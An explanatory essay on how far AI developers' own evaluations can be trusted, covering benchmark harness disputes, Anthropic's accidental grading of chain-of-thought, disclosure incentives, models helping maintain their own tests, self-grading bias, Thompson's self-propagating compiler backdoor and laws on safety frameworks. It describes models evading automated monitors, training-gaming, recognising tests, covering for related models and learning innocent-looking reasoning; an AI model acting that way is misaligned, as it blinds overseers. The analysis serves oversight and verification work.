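OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness understates what its models can do. It explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Turning on two settings that ChatGPT uses raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons fair, according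 to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer will get from OpenAI's own products, while the standard score shows how models compare under equal conditions. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's table, Fable scored 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's own settings, but ranks below Astra.

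ARC Prize ran both tests of GPT-6 Astra, on games it does not publish, so OpenAI did not produce either score. But OpenAI chose which one to advertise, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher one, 99.9%. Readers could find the lower score because ARC Prize released both on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Without an independent tester, a sceptic would have needed a substantial budget, since each run cost ARC Prize between about $17,000 and $50,000.

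### What happened with o3 and FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows how much a reader can miss when the tester is less independent. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored below 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested the released version, which solved about 10%.

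Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's figure apparently came from an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The change in problem set cannot explain the whole gap. 25.2% of 180 is about 45 problems, so even if the larger set included all of those and o3 failed every new problem, it would have scored about 16%. OpenAI staff also said that they had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. The company's figure may well have been accurate for the system it tested, which customers could not buy.

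OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing this until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it complied.

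To address this, Epoch withheld the solutions to about fifty problems from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen than on these, that would suggest the solutions had leaked into its training. The comparison gives outsiders some evidence about training without access to the training records. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the benchmark can now show little further improvement in the best models.

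### Anthropic's corrections about training on reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. How much they can learn depends on how the developer trained the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task (each attempt is an *episode*), a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better, so developers try to hide the reasoning from the scorer.

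In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card stating that reinforcement learning had not rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's later disclosures do not contradict this.

In the Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, Anthropic admitted that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of training episodes, all involving simulated requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. Over the next month, the company corrected other parts of the card, lowering one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and another from 53.1% to 53.0%.

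Mythos Preview followed in April. Its card mentions only an "incident" that could have influenced how it and other recent models use their reasoning, and refers readers to a separate alignment risk update. In that update, Anthropic disclosed that an error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its screen, office work and some science and technical tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave no percentage for those two models and redacted some details to protect its intellectual property. But the Opus 4.6 card had left out an error that may have been hundreds of times larger than the one it reported.

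Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. An outsider would have had even less evidence, because a finished model contains no readable record of what the scorer saw. Suspiciously clean reasoning could also come from older models, because Anthropic trains its models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

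Even specialists could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had let the scorers used in training see its models' chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, criticized Anthropic for this mistake in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that scorers had seen the reasoning in some of them too, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts.

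The larger Anthropic error would have been easy to find for someone with access to the training records. Redwood Research suggests looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the scorer received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be only about 1%. Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work.

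An outside auditor could have done the same work, but none had the necessary access, which is the main reason only Anthropic could make the statement. The auditor would have had to draw the sample from the complete records, because a sample chosen by the company could leave out the faulty episodes.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on how much they make public. It has 100 indicators worth a point each, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays people who prepare its data. Ten developers averaged 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies revealed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

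The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators for the 2025 edition, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, Meta was in both editions, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Scores also vary widely between companies. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

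According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of the 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the Index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. A high score means that a company has published a lot, not that the information is accurate or the model is safe. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% was also a disclosure.

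### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their claims, buyers should count a seller's silence heavily against it. Suppose that models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each developer can prove its own score for free. If nobody published their scores, customers would assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the developers still silent averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the developers with the very lowest scores had any reason to stay silent.

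The argument fails if customers can't check the claims. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that free, unverifiable statements are informative only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want similar things. In the standard example from their paper, put on a 100-point scale, a developer that wants customers to rate its model 10 points higher than it deserves can credibly tell them only whether the deserved score is above or below 30. If it wants a rating 25 points too high, nothing it says is informative.

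AI developers only partly meet Grossman and Milgrom's assumptions. One reason is that publishing often harms the developer, since details of training data can help competitors and give copyright holders grounds to sue. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing 10 rating points. Developers that score below 20 would then stay silent, because readers would assume they score 10, the average for silent developers, and publishing would leave them with less than that. If the harm were equivalent to 40 points, everyone below 80 would stay silent. Their average would be 40, so silence would be only a mildly bad sign.

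Customers must also know that the developer has the information it isn't disclosing. Everyone knows that a developer has records of its training data, but outsiders often can't tell which safety tests it has run. If half of all developers had never run a particular test, a developer that had run it and scored below about 41 could stay silent and pass for one that hadn't.

Finally, customers have to care. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on matters such as data and computing power. Business buyers may ask more questions than people who use a chatbot at home, though four companies are a small sample. Companies still differ widely in how much they disclose, whereas they should have converged if Grossman and Milgrom's argument applied across the industry.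 Stanford HAI attributes the spread mainly to individual companies' priorities, not to industry-wide incentives. Legal duties to publish could change those incentives.

The argument works best for standard benchmarks. The scores are easy to publish and fairly easy to check, and everyone assumes that a large developer has them, so a missing score should count against the model. Silence about training data is harder to interpret because a developer with nothing shameful to hide may still fear a lawsuit. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that a statement such as "we did not train on the reasoning" deserves little weight unless making it falsely would harm the developer.

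### Claims specific enough to be wrong

The best defence of long, detailed cards is that the developer has to answer for a precise statement if a leak, a lawsuit or the company's own investigation later shows that the statement was false. If Anthropic had written only that it took care over training, the 8% figure would not have contradicted anything. Because the Opus 4.6 card gave a number, Redwood Research could compare the two errors and argue that Anthropic's processes were inadequate. Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the problem and noted that its risk assessment did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning.

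Like the admission by Wirecard's board, Anthropic's disclosure of the larger error is fairly strong evidence that the error occurred, but it does not show that the card's other claims are accurate. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes two separate grades, one for how clearly a document states and supports a claim and one for how much confidence the evidence deserves. A card could then get a high grade for explaining a test and a lower one for confidence in the result, because only the company had seen the data.

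Developers also face little risk of exposure when only they can check a claim. The Opus 4.6 figure came into question only because Anthropic found a second error and chose to publish it. A less candid developer could have kept quiet, and one that had never published a figure would have had nothing to correct. Readers who think worse of Anthropic for its admission should therefore be at least as wary of developers that have published nothing about whether they train on their models' reasoning. Otherwise, a developer's safest policy is to disclose less in its cards.

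## Claude Opus 4.6: a model that helped maintain its own tests

Most of the numbers in a system card come from the developer's own testing software. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own tests, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

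Anthropic warned that a *misaligned* model, one with goals its makers did not intend, could influence the software designed to measure it. It also said that as models improve and deadlines stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant this time because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce models that consistently pursue dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The company said it was monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures, but did not describe them.

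Critics called the second reason circular, and to a large extent it is. If a model had tampered with its tests to hide its goals, Anthropic would also have found no evidence. The reason isn't entirely circular, because outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute ran tests too. The first reason doesn't depend on Opus 4.6's results, but it does depend on Anthropic having judged earlier models correctly, probably by similar methods. The card also reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. This ability makes a lack of evidence less reassuring, though it doesn't show intent.

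A repair can also distort a result without any bad intent. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%, and 30 of its failures happened because the testing software crashed. If the model fixes the crashes by skipping those tasks, its score rises to 400 out of 470, or about 85%. Reviewers in a hurry may miss this, though a careful reading of the change would reveal it. A simple safeguard would be to rerun an older model after each repair and check whether its score moves, which would show that the repair had changed the test.

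In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, objecting to the debugging and to how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did. Mowshowitz would probably have accepted the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly. He thought nobody had enough time to prepare the necessary tools. Neither critic had evidence that Opus 4.6 had tampered with anything.

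A test result can depend on the tested model in three ways. The model or a closely related one can build or grade the test, the same tests can guide the model's training, and the model can detect that it is being tested.

### A close relative as grader

Anthropic relied heavily on its previous model, Opus 4.7, to assess Claude Opus 4.8, and concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing the new model remained low. According to a published critique of the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.7 summarised transcripts of the new model's training so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. The critique also says that a variant of Opus 4.7 shared the role of investigator with Mythos Preview in about 2,600 automated test sessions, and that Opus 4.7 graded how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

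Anthropic acknowledged that the grades might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether the grader was more generous when told that a text came from Claude, and concluded that favouritism did not explain much. According to the critique, this check can't detect a blind spot that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 share. If both learned the same mistaken idea of what an honest answer looks like, the grader will approve the mistake whether or not it is told that Claude wrote the text.

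A related model's objections can still be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 card and access to internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the assessment mostly accurate but pointed out that no test looked for *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves well during training for strategic reasons. Readers can check that objection for themselves, so it doesn't matter much who made it, and it is worth far more than the model's general approval.

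In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluation process relies more and more on its own models. As those models build and grade more of the tests, each new model's results will depend more on its predecessors.

### Tests that also guide training

Developers test many *snapshots*, copies of a model saved during training, and use the results to decide what to fix. In 2025 a critic of the system card for Claude 4, an earlier generation, pointed out that if a company keeps doing this until a model passes enough of the tests, any model it releases will have passed. That model could be well behaved, but it could also be one that behaves well only in situations resembling the tests, or one that deceives its testers in order to be released.

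The effect can be large even if training never teaches the model to pass. Suppose an untrustworthy snapshot passes a test by luck 5% of the time, and the company tests up to 20 snapshots until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The likelihood ratio of the final pass falls from 20 to about 1.6, even though nobody hid a result or meant to cheat. Snapshots from one training run are rarely independent, which reduces the effect, but training on what the tests revealed increases it.

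Anthropic researchers who had worked on the Claude 4 card replied that they had not trained the model hard against their alignment tests, which look for harmful goals and deception. Much of that testing was improvised, so the model had no fixed set of questions to learn. They also argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. But they conceded that repeated improvised testing eventually runs into the same problem, and that they had not deliberately saved any tests for the end.

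The natural remedy is to hold back some tests, though each works only once. If the model fails a test and the company retrains it and runs the same test again, that test has influenced training too.

Testing many snapshots is safer when the company counts the worst result instead of the best. For dangerous abilities, such as helping make biological weapons, Anthropic combined the scores from every Opus 4.6 snapshot it tested, including versions without safety training. A high score from any of them counted against the release, so more testing could only make the company more cautious.

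A test that never influenced training may still mislead if the model recognises it as a test. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from real use, the model was right 79% of the time. A model that can tell them apart may still behave the same way in both, but the test results alone can't show whether it does.

### Two worlds that look the same

A company with no trusted answers to check a model against might ask the model, or other models, how reliable it is. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what this can achieve. The theorem concerns *calibration*, how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and similarly at other levels, so its *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero.

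According to the theorem, any method that estimates this error without using correct answers will be wrong by at least min(*L*, 1)/2 in the worst case, where *L* limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. When *L* is 1 or more, the method can be wrong by at least one half on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Imagine a model that answers 1,000 questions, each with 100% confidence:

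1. In one world every answer is right, so the calibration error is 0.
2. In the other every answer is wrong, so the calibration error is 1.
3. The questions, the answers, the stated confidence and the model's internal workings are the same in both worlds.
4. A method that uses only those things must give the same estimate, *v*, in both. It is wrong by *v* in one world and by 1 − *v* in the other.
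5. These two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

A cleverer judge or more computing power doesn't help, because the judge still sees the same material. The judge can tell the worlds apart only with information that differs between them, such as an answer key from outside.

This result is about the worst case, so Wang's summary that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration" overstates it. A judge that knows arithmetic can rule out the possibility that "4" is the wrong answer to 2 + 2, because its own knowledge serves as an answer key. That works for easy questions but not for those at the edge of what any model knows, and someone still has to find out how good the judge's knowledge is.

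Models' confidence is also useful in practice. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Wang found that all three models tested were right more often when they were more confident. Their confidence did not predict the size of their calibration error well, but the evidence for this is thin. One correlation of −0.50 was not statistically significant, which suggests that there were very few data points.

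The theorem doesn't cover hidden goals, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a model with good intentions and a model that hides bad intentions well would get the same results on a set of tests, passing those tests has a likelihood ratio of 1. Anthropic therefore needed some evidence outside Opus 4.6's influence.

### How much models favour their own work

Experiments on self-grading have had mixed results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had models check solutions to hard science and mathematics problems for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and testing it on a few cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. The two other checkers, from Google and Anthropic, flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was harsher on its own work than they were. GPT-5.2 is a strict marker in general. The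 gap between its two figures may reflect leniency towards itself, but some of it could be because its solutions contained fewer shortcuts.

The researchers nevertheless barred every model from voting on its own solutions in their final panel. This reduced the panel's agreement with human experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. They accepted the drop because they wanted to compare models fairly, and even a mild bias could change the ranking.

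Their panel also shows that avoiding self-grading is not enough, since it missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. In an example from an earlier version with a single checker, a solution claimed that exhaustive testing had shown a certain number to be prime, and the checker accepted the claim. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

Ghanem (2026) describes clearer evidence of favouritism in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Panickssery and colleagues found that language models acting as graders recognise their own writing and score it more favourably than human annotators do. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. A developer that lets its model choose between the model's analysis of a safety test and a researcher's could end up with the worse one.

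### Thompson's compiler

Programmers met the problem of a tool that helps to check itself long before language models existed. A *compiler* translates *source code*, which people can read, into an *executable*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture how to hide an attack in this arrangement:

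1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the program for logging in and slips in a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this. So the attacker adds a second piece of code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces whenever it compiles that.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
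4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source, which is now innocent again.
5. From then on, whenever someone compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts both additions back.

The source code is harmless, but each new compiler is corrupt, and so is every login program it compiles. Recompiling everything from clean source does not help, because the corrupt compiler does the recompiling. Thompson had actually built the attack, and Russ Cox published the code with notes in 2023.

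A model that repairs its own tests or helps train its successor could in principle pass on a fault in a similar way, without leaving a trace in anything staff read. Nobody has shown that a Claude model has done this.

### Wheeler's second compiler

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. He calls it *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose you suspect a compiler's executable, A, and have the source code that supposedly produced it.

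1. Compile the source with A itself and confirm that the result is identical to A. Otherwise the later comparison would mean nothing.
2. Compile the same source with an unrelated compiler, T. Call the result B. It will not match A, because T chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave as the source says.
3. Compile the source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

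If A doesn't contain Thompson's additions, A and B are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Compiling the source with A gives A, so C, the result of compiling it with B, must match A. If A does contain the additions, B doesn't have them and can't put them into C, so A and C will differ.

T can be slow, out of date or unreliable for other purposes. It could even contain somebody else's secret password. It only has to compile this source correctly, without inserting the same corruption that A carries, which is a much weaker requirement than trusting T. To defeat the check, an attacker would have had to corrupt T in advance, in a way that targets this particular compiler. The person doing the check can pick T from many candidates without announcing the choice, so the party under suspicion doesn't choose the checker.

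Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GCC compiler. The method also detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler written by Wolfgang Goerigk. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source to see whether it is safe. The method also needs compilers that always produce the same output from the same input.

### Judges from another laboratory

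The obvious equivalent for AI is testing by another company's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse. VentureBeat reported that, in both companies' tests, models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to get around their safety rules better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

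In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on its own models and those of five other developers to look for harmful behaviour by autonomous agents. Only the other developers' models got an outside examiner this way. A regular exchange, in which developers test each other's models, would be fairer. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies were close to agreeing on one.

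A rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and a company's own staff may not. But when two rivals review each other's models, each knows the other will soon be writing about its own, which could lead both to soften their criticism. Publishing the full results would reduce that risk.

Another laboratory's model is a promising check against the kind of corruption Thompson described, serving the same role as a second compiler. If Claude models had learned to cover for one another, there would be no obvious reason for a GPT model to cover for them too. Another laboratory's model is less promising as a check against ordinary mistakes, because two models can make the same ones without any attacker. They learn from much of the same public text, and their makers use similar training methods.

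Researchers have measured this overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with an answer key. They then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

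The table gives their results for 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark called RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models from Google | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
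| The six, plus five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three judges from different companies were no more independent of one another than three from Google. The small models' errors overlapped much less with the leading models' errors, but the small models also made more errors, so the panel with the most independent information was not the most accurate.

These correlations may overstate the problem. The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each wrong on about 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, any two judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges were both wrong 7.7 times as often as that, or on about 5% of pairs. Some of these shared errors could come from faults in the answer key, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the problems in their sample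 were defective. A similar rate in RewardBench would account for more than half of the 5%.

The pattern also appears in other studies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were together equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are debatable too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of that type.

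A partly independent second opinion can still be useful. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a program and ran each on a million test inputs. Many versions failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Those programs had exact outputs to compare, as Wheeler's compilers do, whereas a person has to decide when two judges disagree about whether an answer was deceptive.

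Standards for independent verification normally require the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem notes that two companies can meet all three requirements and still use the same underlying model. He proposes measuring independence directly, by comparing how often a checker misses the developer's own faults with how often it misses faults someone else planted. If a GPT judge misses 20% of planted faults but 60% of Claude's, the ratio is 3 and the judge shares many of Claude's blind spots. A ratio near 1 would support using the judge as Wheeler used his second compiler.

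Measuring this requires faults found by people, or by tools such as proof checkers that do not learn from the same text as the models. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes judges share. A small set is enough to find common mistakes but would probably miss rare ones, as would a sample of 100 training episodes.

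## Safety frameworks: companies that set, apply and report on their own rules

Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which precautions it needs. Since 2023 the largest developers have published *safety frameworks*, their rules for making these decisions when the possible harm is severe. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will use if a model acquires them. The company writes these rules, applies them to its own models and tells the public whether it has followed them.

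### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. One danger it covers is AI that automates AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage the other dangers. Anthropic considers the threshold for this danger crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

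Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's advances are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double pace is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The July version added that AI help does not count if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, progress might have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools but stayed at ninefold with them. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 is 9, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that such a trend would probably continue at the same speed. That may be right, but in February Anthropic admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research.

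Anthropic controls all six steps between setting a threshold and reporting on it:

| Step | Who does it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company |
| Running the tests | Anthropic's experts | Outside testers, where Anthropic thinks it appropriate |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed it | Anthropic; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the assessment | Outside reviewers, who can disagree but not overrule |
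| Approving release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks |
| Changing the rules | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Trust, which the board consults |
| Telling the public | Anthropic, which may redact its reports | Outside reviewers, who can criticise the redactions |

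The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outsider, since its members hold no shares in Anthropic. It can appoint directors but can't veto an ordinary release.

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls the threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic defines the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so the company largely decides when it must obtain a review. The Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR, a research group that tests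 AI models, access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, including the one that let the Trust request reviews. Others relaxed a rule the company had found hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months because, the company said, the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing.

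The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

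This is a good reason to let someone else judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is also a partial defence of the change, because a company that no longer has to stop at the threshold has less reason to deny reaching it. The company may therefore report more honestly, even though its commitments are weaker.

### What the laws add

Companies used to risk little more than bad publicity if they broke their own safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and release a report with each new frontier model. They can change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

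Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that under California's law, a risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, for example through a weapon built with a model's help. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Mintz (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and notify law enforcement within 24 hours if harm is imminent.

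New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by signing the EU Code of Practice, which commits them to write a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model. The Office can demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

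Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a $1 million penalty would equal less than half an hour's revenue, whereas a penalty of 3% of annual turnover would be about $600 million.

All three regimes leave developers to set most of their own thresholds, and a developer can write a separate framework for the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, whose watchdog group, the Midas Project, campaigns for stricter rules, finds it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI released a document for California and the EU in May, and said its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that attract the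 most public attention.

### What a regulator still has to be told

These laws give regulators more information, but most of it comes from the developer. The deadline for reporting incidents helps little if the company doesn't notice one or decides it isn't serious enough to report. A regulator would also usually need the company's records to find out which tests the company ran but didn't report, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether managers overruled their safety staff.

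Outsiders can be unsure even which model a product runs on. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of its Deep Think reasoning mode. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier ones applied. Google later added that it had done further tests. A week after the release, it published a separate model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Outsiders could not determine this by using the product.

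It can also be unclear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

California's Attorney General can demand records but needs a reason to ask for them and enough expertise to understand them. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the office plans to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can test a model without relying on the developer's results, though it would still need the developer's records to learn how the model was trained.

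### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Most governments have less power than that. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and nineteen countries, including Japan, Brazil and Kenya, that host no leading developer. They looked for provisions (individual rules or recommendations) in laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills.

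Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions studied had provisions on evaluating AI, 136 in total. Only six of these, or about 4%, were in binding law. Two of the six require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. The other four include a Brazilian rule on auditing AI used in courts.

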